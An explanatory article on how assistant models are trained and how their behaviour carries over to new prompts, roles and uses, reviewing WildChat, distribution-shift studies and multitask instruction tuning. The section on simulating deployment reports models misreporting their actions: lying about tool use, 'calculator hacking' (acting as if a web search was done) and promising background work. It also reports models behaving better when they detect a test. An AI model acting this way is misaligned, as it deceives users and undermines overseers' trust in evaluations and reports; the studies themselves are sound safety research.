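# How language-model assistants generalise across conversational roles and kinds of use

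## How an assistant is trained, and what it is trained on

A language-model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies in text to what a person types. It runs on a language model, a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers tune these models mostly on conversations in which one person asks and the model answers. This is the dominant usage pattern, the kind of conversation that makes up most of a model's tuning data or traffic. But people also have the same models play a customer, negotiate with another assistant, join a group chat or operate a computer for an hour at a stretch. In each of these the model has a different role, or part in the conversation. If good behaviour carries over from the dominant pattern to these other roles and uses, it generalises, but the training procedure gives some reasons to doubt that it does.

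### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages, outlined in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). In pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next token (a chunk of text, very roughly three-quarters of an English word) over an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training is all the tuning that then turns the base model into an assistant.

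Both stages work on a plain sequence of tokens, so a conversation has to be converted into one. A chat template does this by inserting markers that show which text comes from the system (standing instructions, usually at the start), which from the user and which from the assistant. The markers are a convention and differ between models. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for language models, shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they were tuned from the same base model. The guide warns that performance is drastically worse with the wrong markers. It also says that if a program leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A tuned assistant still works by continuing text, and it relies heavily on the marker to determine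 whose words come next.

Chat templates have gained roles as assistants have been put to new uses. Course material from Hugging Face includes a "tool" role for results from a calculator or a weather service, and XTuner's *Chat Template Description* notes that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS adds a "developer" role. The usual set still has a single "user" role, which fits awkwardly when several people take part in a conversation.

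### What supervised fine-tuning trains

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. For a conversation made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and pθ is the probability the model gives a token based on all the tokens before it. The mask mₜ equals 1 when token t belongs to an assistant turn and 0 otherwise.

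*When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a forum post, gives an example in which the user writes "Tell me a joke" and the assistant replies "I refuse to engage in humor." Only the words of the refusal count towards the loss. The model is not trained to predict the request, but the probabilities it assigns to the refusal depend on the request as context. If the conversation continues, the loss still includes only the assistant's replies.

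So the model gets no direct training on writing user turns. The loss is the same whether the model gives the user's words a probability of one in ten or one in a billion. But the same weights produce the probabilities at every position, so an update that makes the refusal more likely can also change what the model would write as the user. The loss doesn't measure or control that change. The model may also get a little practice at user-like text despite the mask, because, as a commenter on the post observes, assistants often quote long stretches of the user's prompt in their replies. The commenter leaves open whether copying a prompt teaches a model to compose one.

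Masking is commonly advised but not always used. The post calls its omission the most common mistake in empirical alignment research, and gives one second-hand anecdote about a customer-service model from 2021 whose builder trained on both sides of the conversation. In a demonstration, the model made a sexual remark to a potential customer, and the builder later worked out that a user had once typed it. Another commenter doubts that training on both sides is a mistake in general, since models often improve when they train on related side tasks. The post's author replies that the worry is mainly about research, and that frequent trouble in ordinary commercial products would be mildly surprising. The machine-learning writer Raschka discusses "instruction modeling", a variant in which the loss also covers the instruction and excludes only the template's markers. A given assistant may therefore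 have been trained on the user's side of the conversation too.

### What reinforcement learning trains

SFT needs a correct reply to copy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only a judgement about which of two replies is better. People compare responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The assistant then generates responses to a set of prompts, and the developer adjusts its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, states the objective as the expected reward over the prompts minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a finite set of prompts one can write it as

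J(π) = Σₓ D(x) · ( R(x) − β · K(x) )

where

- π is the model in training, and D(x) is the share of prompt x in the prompt set;
- R(x) is the average reward of the responses that π writes to x;
- K(x) is the penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over those same responses, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), with y for a response and π₀ for the starting model;
- β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

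If a prompt is not in the set, its share D(x) is zero and its term drops out of the sum. The developer computes the reward and the penalty on the same prompts, so the reward does not improve the model's behaviour on the missing prompt, and the penalty does not keep that behaviour where it was. The model's later behaviour on that prompt depends on how changes made for other prompts spread through the shared weights.

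Rare prompts have only slightly more influence on training. Suppose 99% of the prompts are single questions and 1% are group conversations. Ignoring the penalty, a change that raises the average reward on single questions by 0.1 adds 0.099 to the objective. If the same change lowered the average reward on group conversations by 9, it would subtract only 0.09, so training would still push the model towards it.

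The argument also applies to a newer variant that Chatterji and colleagues mention, in which a function with access to the true answer replaces the reward model. It doesn't imply that behaviour outside the prompt set is bad. The effects of training spread through shared weights, which is also why an assistant can answer a question that nobody put in its training data. But the objective doesn't guarantee that such behaviour will be good or bad, so one has to measure it.

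### Three ways in which a conversation can depart from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Data that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and other data are called out-of-distribution. For conversations, it helps to distinguish three kinds of shift. A shop might, for example, tune an assistant on English conversations about parcels, each consisting of one question and one answer.

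- **What is asked.** Customers begin to write in Portuguese, or to ask about import tax. The layout of the conversation and the model's part in it stay as they were.
- **The form of the conversation.** The same complaint about the same parcel now comes out over nine messages, or two customers write in one thread.
- **The model's role.** The shop has the model write the complaints, so that new staff can practise on them, or lets it issue refunds through the shop's software.

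The two objectives affect these three kinds of change differently. A question about import tax may be missing from the prompt set, but the set contains thousands of similar questions with the same structure. In a nine-message complaint, the model has to write its later replies in a context that includes its earlier ones, and single-question data contain no such context. Writing the customer's part requires the kind of text that the SFT mask leaves out. A change of topic is therefore probably the mildest of the three, though this is a guess from the training procedure, and a large enough change of topic or language could well change that order. Real cases also mix these changes, as when an assistant that issues refunds has a new role and works through a longer chain of steps.

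### Why an average can fall when no skill has changed

Suppose that a model succeeds on 95% of conversations in the dominant pattern and on 60% of all others. If 90% of its traffic follows the dominant pattern, its average success rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If the traffic moves to an even split, the average becomes

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The model is the same in both lines, and so is its skill at each kind of conversation. Someone who saw only the averages would report a drop of 14 points and might look for a fault in the latest update. An average can just as easily hide a real decline. Suppose an update raises success on the dominant pattern to 98% but cuts it to 40% on the rest. On the 90/10 mix, the average rises from 91.5% to 92.2%, even though a tenth of the conversations have become much worse. Measuring success separately for each kind of conversation avoids both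 mistakes, provided that someone has collected examples of the rarer kinds.

### Perplexity and LLM judges

Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and lower values mean better prediction. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 1/1000 instead, the product would be 1/8000 and the perplexity would be 20, so a single surprising token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text.

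Perplexity uses the same sum as the SFT loss, but without the mask. If a developer masks user turns, fine-tuning doesn't train the assistant to predict them, so the tuned model's perplexity on a user's prompt is partly a by-product of training on other text. High perplexity on a prompt also doesn't mean the model will answer it badly. Perplexity is more useful as one part of measures that compare two sets of prompts.

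Researchers often grade answers with an LLM judge, a language model that receives written criteria and either one response or two competing ones, then returns a score or a preference. LLM judges are fast and cheap enough for many thousands of comparisons, but they can be biased, so researchers need to check the results against human judgments.

### What people use assistants for

The largest usage studies come from the companies that run the assistants. For OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, with up to ten earlier messages as context, and no person read them. The researchers validated the sorting against human labels on WildChat, a public set of conversations. These were the main topics and how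 their shares moved in a year:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, ideas) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |

Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked the model to produce something in 40%, and expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything in 11%. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages over the whole sample, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

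OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages, still behind guidance, writing and information-seeking. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, and that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The most recent release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

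Claude's traffic looks quite different from ChatGPT's. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), the March report of the company's Economic Index, covers one week of February 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, the sample held one million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's interface for programmers, and coding was the top use at 35%. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% three months earlier. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) reported the earlier figure and identified more than 3,000 different work tasks. An assistant tuned to ChatGPT's mix of requests would therefore receive considerably different requests if it took over Claude's users, and vice versa.

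Anthropic (2026) writes in the June edition of the index that a year earlier most use of Claude was conversation between a user and an assistant, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks, in which the model acts through tools over many steps. In chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product, the most common outputs are explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and technical work account for about a sixth. That figure is not comparable with the 35% above, because it is based on outputs and excludes the coding agent Claude Code.

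Anthropic also rated how much each session left to the model's own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork sessions. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs, and about two thirds came from people leaving more decisions to the model on the same tasks. Blog posts are the clearest case. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces one has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. The form of the conversation therefore shifts with little change in topic.

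Most of these categories record what people ask for and give much less information about how many parties take part or which role the model has. The 0.4% for games and role play measures a topic, so it can't be used to estimate how often assistants play someone else. The categories are also broad. A separate work with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), classifies conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and points out that "seeking information" covers anything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. It still uses OpenAI's categories because the only population-scale descriptions of ChatGPT use are based on them.

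The share of conversations devoted to a particular use does not show how much of the training data covers it. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for model training. This implies that other users' messages are available for training, but not how many of them OpenAI uses or in what proportions. A developer can give heavy weight to a kind of conversation that users rarely have, or drop a common one that the model already handles well. Lambert notes that leading developers do not release the full details of their training, so outside researchers who call a prompt or a role out-of-distribution for a commercial assistant are usually inferring this from traffic and from the model's behaviour.

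## Measuring how real users' prompts change

Outside researchers can recreate a shift in users' prompts on a small scale by tuning a model on prompts from one set of people and testing it on prompts from another. They need a large collection of real conversations with timestamps and some clue to who wrote each one. WildChat is one of the few public collections with both.

### The WildChat conversations

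For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered two free online chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. About 41% of the conversations have more than one exchange, and 53% of the turns are in English. Users needed no account, so they are identified only by a scrambled (hashed) IP address, a country and a region.

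These users were unrepresentative of the public. The chatbots sat on Hugging Face's website, where most visitors probably work in computing, and links to them circulated on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that anonymity attracted people who did not want their conversations traced to them; at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged more than 10% of user turns as toxic. Among the English conversations in a sample, about 62% opened with a request for help with writing and under 7% with a request about code. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, also reports a distinct cluster of requests for prompts to paste into the image generator Midjourney.

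An internet address doesn't reliably identify a person. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of how conversations change over time, uses a later and larger release, in which 2.5 million conversations come from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 per address. The paper treats its results about individual users with caution. It also excludes everything from September 2024 onwards, because the daily counts then show huge spikes that don't look like people chatting.

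### Mismatched models and oracles

The largest study of changing prompts is *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), which uses a method called LENS. Seegmiller and Preum took the opening prompt and ChatGPT's first reply from each non-toxic English conversation in WildChat, removed repeated prompts, and split the remaining 479,000 pairs along three axes.

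- **Time.** They sorted the pairs by date and cut them into twelve blocks of equal size, which they call months. A model trains on everything up to one month and faces prompts from a later one. This gives 64 settings.
- **User group.** They sorted internet addresses by when they first appeared (early, medium or late) and by how many prompts they sent per day (low, medium or high). One of the nine combinations had too little data. The other eight give 56 settings, in which a model trains on one group and faces another.
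- **Location.** Nine regions had enough data, among them California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. They give 72 settings.

The 192 settings use 27 different training sets. Seegmiller and Preum tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, which makes 81 models. Each training set held 10,000 pairs, except those for locations, which held 5,000.

A raw score on the new prompts would be hard to interpret. A model tuned on Californian prompts might do badly on prompts from Tokyo simply because the Tokyo prompts are harder. So for every setting, Seegmiller and Preum compared the mismatched model, tuned on data unlike the test prompts, with an "oracle" tuned on data like them. The oracle started from the same base model and trained on the same amount of data, which excluded the test prompts themselves. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which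 answer was better or declared a tie. The main result is the head-to-head loss rate, the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost. In one setting, a Qwen2.5-7B model tuned on months 0 to 3 was tested on prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of comparisons to its oracle, won 30% and tied 15%.

The oracles match the test prompts less closely for time than for user groups and locations. For user groups and locations, all of the oracle's training data come from the same group or place as the test prompts. For time, the data come from every month up to and including the test month. In the example just given, the oracle trained on months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its data came from month 7, and about half came from the same four months as the mismatched model's data.

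### MAUVE, the delta-score and BLEU

Seegmiller and Preum measured how much two sets of prompts differ by applying several metrics to 1,000 prompts from each. Two of the metrics use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The embeddings came from the tuned models.

MAUVE compares how often different kinds of prompt occur in the two sets. It works in four steps.

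1. Pool the embeddings and group them into clusters.
2. Work out what share of each set falls into each cluster. Call these shares P for the training prompts and Q for the later ones.
3. Mix the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measure how far P and Q each lie from the mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. Turn each distance into a closeness between 0 and 1 by computing exp(−c · KL), where c is a constant, usually 5.
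4. Repeat this for many values of λ between 0 and 1, plot one closeness against the other, and take the area under the curve.

Suppose there are only two clusters, stories and code. Stories make up 80% of the training prompts and 40% of the later ones, so an even mixture of the two sets is 60% stories. The training prompts have a divergence of 0.092 from the mixture and a closeness of 0.63, and the later prompts have a divergence of 0.081 and a closeness of 0.67. Over all mixtures, the area is about 0.74. It would be 1 for identical sets and close to 0 for sets with no cluster in common.

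The delta-score measures how typical the later prompts are of the training prompts. It gives every prompt a depth, which is high if the prompt is similar to the training prompts in general and low if it is unusual among them. The score is the probability that a random later prompt is at least as deep as a random training prompt. If three training prompts have depths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three later ones have 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the later prompt is deeper in three of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 3/9, or about 0.33. A score of 0.5 means no shift by this measure, but the sets may still differ. If half of the later prompts were more typical than the training prompts and half were less typical, the two changes could cancel out.

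BLEU, which researchers developed to grade machine translation, counts how many of the sequences of one to four words in one set of prompts also occur in the other, so it misses paraphrases.

### What the study found

The table gives averages over the three base models. The random column shows results for pairs of sets drawn at random from all the English prompts, as a baseline for no shift. Lower MAUVE, delta-score or BLEU, or higher perplexity, means more shift.

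| | Time | User group | Location | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Delta-score | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity, as published | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0186 | 0.0086 |
| Loss rate against the oracle | 44% | 87% | 88% | not reported |
| Win rate | 37% | 2% | 1% | not reported |
| Tie rate | 16% | 9% | 9% | not reported |

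Losses, wins and ties add up to only 97% or 98%, and the paper doesn't account for the rest.

In their abstract, Seegmiller and Preum report large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". This figure is the average of the loss rates, which don't measure how much worse the losing answers were, so it doesn't mean that the models became 73% worse. If a judge scored every oracle answer 8.0 out of 10 and every mismatched answer 7.9, the loss rate would be 100%, but the scores would be only about 1% lower. Zero is also the wrong baseline for a loss rate, because two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose 42% of the time.

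By this measure, the loss over time is small. Excluding ties, the oracle won about 54% of comparisons across time periods, about 98% across user groups and about 99% across locations.

To see what had changed in the prompts, Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs, each with one prompt typical of the training set and one unusual for that set. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. For example, one prompt from month 4 is a request for sentences containing the word "impartial", while one from month 9 is a set of rules for writing Midjourney prompts. Heavy users often reused the same template. The pairs come from the extremes of each set, so they exaggerate the typical change.

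### Shift and loss don't line up

A MAUVE score can't be converted into an expected loss without knowing what kind of shift produced it. User groups have the most similar prompts by MAUVE, the delta-score and BLEU, yet models facing a different user group lose about twice as often as models facing a later month. Locations have a far lower MAUVE than user groups but almost the same loss rate. Similarity and loss are more closely related within a single kind of shift. Seegmiller and Preum report that loss tends to grow with the time lag, and that California and Tokyo, which have unusually similar prompts for two regions, also have a lower loss rate of 77%. But the MAUVE for that pair is 0.54, equal to the average over time, where the loss rate is 44%.

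The weaker oracle explains part of this. A time oracle shares much of its training data with its opponent, so the two models should give similar answers. The published MAUVE scores compare the test prompts only with the mismatched model's data. The paper doesn't report how much closer the oracle's data are to the test prompts, which is more relevant.

Perplexity barely separates shifted sets from random ones, and by this measure user groups have shifted less than chance. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models have seen so much text in pre-training that few prompts have high perplexity. The published values also fall below 1, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so they must have been rescaled in a way the paper doesn't explain. The delta-score depends on which model's embeddings are used. For the same prompts, the score over time is about 0.41 with the two Qwen models' embeddings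 but 0.496 with Llama's, which is practically no shift.

### Who wrote the replies

A model tuned on WildChat learns from the replies as well as the prompts, and those replies come from six versions of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, but from January 2024 it handled more conversations than the GPT-3.5 service. Replies also changed within the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, with the share of toxic ones falling sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023.

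LENS doesn't hold the model version constant. On the time axis, the oracle always has the later cut-off, so for the last months it probably learned from more GPT-4 replies than its opponent did. It might win because those replies are better training data, even if users' prompts had not changed. This alone could explain a lead as small as 44% to 37%.

The same explanation fails for user groups and locations, because every pair is tested in both directions. Suppose group A mostly used GPT-4 and group B mostly used GPT-3.5. A model tuned on A's data should then give better answers to everyone. It would win as the oracle on A's prompts and as the mismatched model on B's prompts, so oracle and mismatched models would win about equally often overall. In fact, the oracle wins by 87% to 2% on average, and the results vary so little between settings that the mismatched model can have won in hardly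 any of them.

### The missing control

Such lopsided scores are surprising for two small models with the same base and training procedure. In a comparable test, Zhao and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on WildChat and compared it with Vicuna, a same-sized model tuned on other user conversations. With GPT-4 as judge, their model won 31% of comparisons, lost 20% and tied 49%. Neither model had trained on prompts like those in the test, so some extra advantage for an oracle is expected, but an advantage that leaves the other model with 2% of the wins needs an explanation.

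Near-duplicate prompts may account for some of the performance loss. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats, but a template with a new message pasted into it would survive, so one person's template could end up in both the oracle's training data and the test. They found one such template several times among their 90 pairs. Their examples by location include a story from Massachusetts set in the TV series *Z Nation* and two requests from Pennsylvania for scripts about college sport, which look like the habits of a few heavy users. If so, differences between locations partly reflect which heavy users live there. Still, light users rarely send templates, and models lose just as much performance on their prompts. The English filter also let through some prompts in other languages, as an example from Paris is in French.

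As a simple control, it would help to draw two separate training sets at random from the same group, call one of the resulting models the oracle, and run the same comparison. The two models should win equally often. If the "oracle" still won nearly every time, something in the procedure would be favouring it, such as the order in which the judge reads the answers. The judge's instructions tell it to ignore order, but the paper mentions no check with the order reversed. Seegmiller and Preum made random splits for the shift measures but report no loss rates for them. Other researchers couldn't easily obtain those rates themselves as of May 2026, because Seegmiller and Preum's repository *pkseeg/lens* (2026) contained only a placeholder for the code. Until someone runs this control, the group and location results are reasonable evidence that training on similar prompts helps, but weak evidence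 about how much.

LENS also tests only a narrow kind of shift. It uses only opening prompts, so a model never has to deal with its own earlier replies, and its role is always to answer one user. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on at most 10,000 examples from one subset of users, while commercial assistants are typically larger and train on much more varied data. Also, no person checked GPT-4o's verdicts.

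### Shifts that the text doesn't show

MAUVE and the delta-score compare a model's representations of prompts, so they miss any change that those representations don't capture. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two ways a representation can omit a relevant fact. The fact may be outside the text, such as who wrote the prompt or, in WildChat, which version of ChatGPT replied, or it may be in the text but get lost when a model turns the text into numbers.

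This matters because people often estimate a model's performance on new data that has no graded answers, usually by reweighting the old data. Suppose complaints make up 20% of a shop's old messages and 60% of its new ones. Each old complaint gets a weight of 3, and every other old message a weight of ½. The weighted average of the model's errors on the old messages estimates its error on the new ones. A "doubly robust" version adds a second model that predicts the error from the text, and its estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are. But suppose the new complaints come from angrier customers, who are harder to satisfy, and the representation doesn't capture anger. The weights stay at 3 and ½, so the estimated error is too low. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

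Lin and colleagues can't remove the bias, but they put a limit on it:

worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

where

- σ is the typical size of the mistakes made by the model that predicts the error;
- ν is the square root of the average squared weight, which is 1 if the old and new data look the same;
- C_Y measures how much better those predictions would be if the omitted variables were known;
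- C_D measures how much the weights would change if they were known;
- ρ measures how far these two effects go together, since a variable causes bias only if it both affects the error and differs between the old and new data.

For the shop, ν² = 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × (½)² = 2, so ν is about 1.41. If σ is 0.5 and the adjusted estimate of the loss is 0.30, a product ρ · C_Y · C_D of 0.1 gives a worst case of about 0.37, and 0.5 gives about 0.65. The analyst can calculate σ and ν from the data, but has to assume a plausible range for ρ, C_Y and C_D because they describe variables that nobody measured. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features and calculating how strong each would have been as an omitted variable.

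Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1 with school competition problems and two sets of altered versions. One set changed only surface details such as the numbers, while the other required different reasoning. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both sets, and more so where the reasoning had changed. They also repeated the calculation with several representations of the problems. For the set with changed reasoning, most of the simpler representations gave ν² close to 1, as if the old and new problems were almost the same, even though there was a clear difference for GPT-4.1. A high MAUVE score can likewise mean either that the prompts are alike or that the embeddings miss the differences between them.

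A developer can also train a model to perform as well as possible in the worst case. In tests on ratings of emotion in sentences and on hate speech, this improved results on the new data up to a point, but overly pessimistic assumptions made them worse. None of these tests involved conversations with an assistant. The method also assumes that every text in the new data could have appeared in the old data, an assumption that fails if people begin to use a model in ways that were previously impossible.

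### Checking predictions against live traffic

Companies that run assistants can check such assumptions against what users send after a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An LLM judge counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the same judge grades real replies, and the researchers compare the predicted rates with the actual ones. They did this for four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The data exclude business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files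 and users who had opted out.

Real conversations have another advantage over invented tests, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with users. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether conversations were tests or ordinary use, it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5% of live conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was close to the rate for live ones.

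When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For disallowed content, where a comparison was possible, it got 12 of 13 such changes right, while OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts got 7. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

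Williams and colleagues then separated the effect of changed prompts from the effect of an imperfect test environment. To measure the environment's effect, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own period of use. The prompts there match live traffic, so any remaining difference from the live rate comes from the environment. To measure the prompts' effect, they compared these replies with those GPT-5.4 wrote, in the same environment, to conversations from GPT-5.2's period. Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

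This is compatible with the heavy losses in LENS because the two studies changed and measured different things. Seegmiller and Preum changed the prompts that small models trained on, and asked which of two answers was better. Williams and colleagues kept a large, broadly trained model fixed, changed only the prompts it answered, and counted rare failures. Their result suggests that ordinary changes over a few months in what ChatGPT users ask have a modest effect on how often such a model misbehaves.

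A longer gap makes the forecasts less accurate. When Williams and colleagues repeated them with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which were two to three years old by then, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even so, an outsider with no access to OpenAI's data can get a rough idea of how often a model fails in ordinary chat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a related analysis of five OpenAI models, found that the actual rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate for 95% of the predictions.

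Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll thought most relevant to agentic work as for the rest. These six include misreporting what the model has done and promising to continue a task in the background. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, and about 3% of the sample was a single greeting. Forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic have a similar limit. They held up under the gradual changes between GPT-5 releases, but Williams and colleagues caution that this is no evidence that they would hold up after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

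## Training on many tasks instead of a few

Seegmiller and Preum tuned each of their models on prompts from one group of people, one place or one stretch of time. Commercial developers mix many kinds of data, partly because they hope a model that has learned enough tasks will also handle ones they didn't think to include. Researchers test this by keeping some tasks out of training and checking whether scores on these held-out tasks rise as the training data become more varied.

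"More varied" can mean several things, and an experiment that changes two of them at once is hard to interpret.

- **Number of tasks.** A model that has learned to translate also learns to summarise articles and to sort reviews.
- **Variety of prompts within a task.** The task is still translation, but the request comes in ten wordings, or sometimes with worked examples and sometimes without.
- **Quality of responses.** The tasks and prompts stay the same, but better writers supply the answers.

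The amount of data is a separate matter, since a developer can double it without changing any of these.

### Deciding what counts as a new task

If a model is trained on four sets of film reviews and tested on a fifth, a good score is little evidence that it can handle new tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) addressed this by grouping 62 research datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They rewrote the datasets as requests in ordinary language and used them to tune a Google model with 137 billion parameters, a form of SFT called instruction tuning. They called the resulting model FLAN. Before testing it on inference, they left the whole inference cluster out of training, along with the paraphrase cluster, which was too similar.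 They therefore needed a separate training run for each cluster they tested.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, held out four types of task from training so they could test a single model, T0, on all four. The four types were inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 has 11 billion parameters and was built from T5, an older family of Google models.

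For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and a few examples, from 88 contributors. They held out 154 tasks for testing, 119 of them in English, and removed from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 English tasks for training.

The collection of 1,616 tasks is not 26 times as broad as the one with 62 datasets, because a single dataset can yield several tasks. Sanh and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the larger collection got 61 tasks out of nine datasets by counting "write a question" and "write an incorrect answer" as separate tasks.

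### What more tasks bring

FLAN beat the untuned model on most held-out datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. Its average BLEU score for translating English into French was 32.9, while the untuned model scored 11.2. But the untuned model scored 31.5 when its prompt included five worked examples, so it could already translate, and tuning on other tasks mostly taught it to do so when asked without examples. Tuning helped less on tests that amounted to finishing a text, which base models already do. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tests, which covered common sense and pronouns.

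Wei and colleagues then varied the number of clusters from one to seven, starting with the largest, and tested each model on three other clusters. The average score rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference. It had not levelled off at seven clusters. Each new cluster also brought new datasets, so in a second experiment they kept all seven clusters and changed only the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to as many as four improved performance on the held-out clusters by almost 10% on average. More examples of a familiar type of task therefore also help with unfamiliar types, provided the examples come from different datasets.

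With hundreds of tasks, Wang and colleagues found a steady but slowing gain, roughly

score ≈ a + b · log₂(n)

where n is the number of training tasks and b is the gain from each doubling. Going from 300 tasks to 600 would bring about as much as going from 50 to 100. More examples of the same tasks did far less, as scores stopped rising at 64 examples per task. For 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 examples in total.

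Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, extended earlier tests to 1,836 tasks, training T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of 8, 25, 50 and so on. Every subset included the same eight tasks, so they could also measure performance on tasks the models had been trained on. Performance on those eight peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though the decline came later and was less steep in larger models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was excluded from training, were still rising at 1,836 tasks for every model but the smallest. They caution that anyone adding more tasks would need to consider their diversity and quality as well as their number.

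Training on many tasks may not help a small model. In FLAN's experiments, tuning improved the performance of models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but worsened that of models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that about 40 training tasks filled the small models' capacity. That limit can't apply to all small models, because Sanh and colleagues saw clear gains with 3 billion parameters. They attribute the difference to T5's pre-training method or to their own more varied prompts, but tested neither explanation. Among T5 models, training on more tasks can make up for smaller size. Wang and colleagues' T5-Large scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, about the same as the 48.4 of the larger T5-3B after 128 tasks.

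### Wordings and formats

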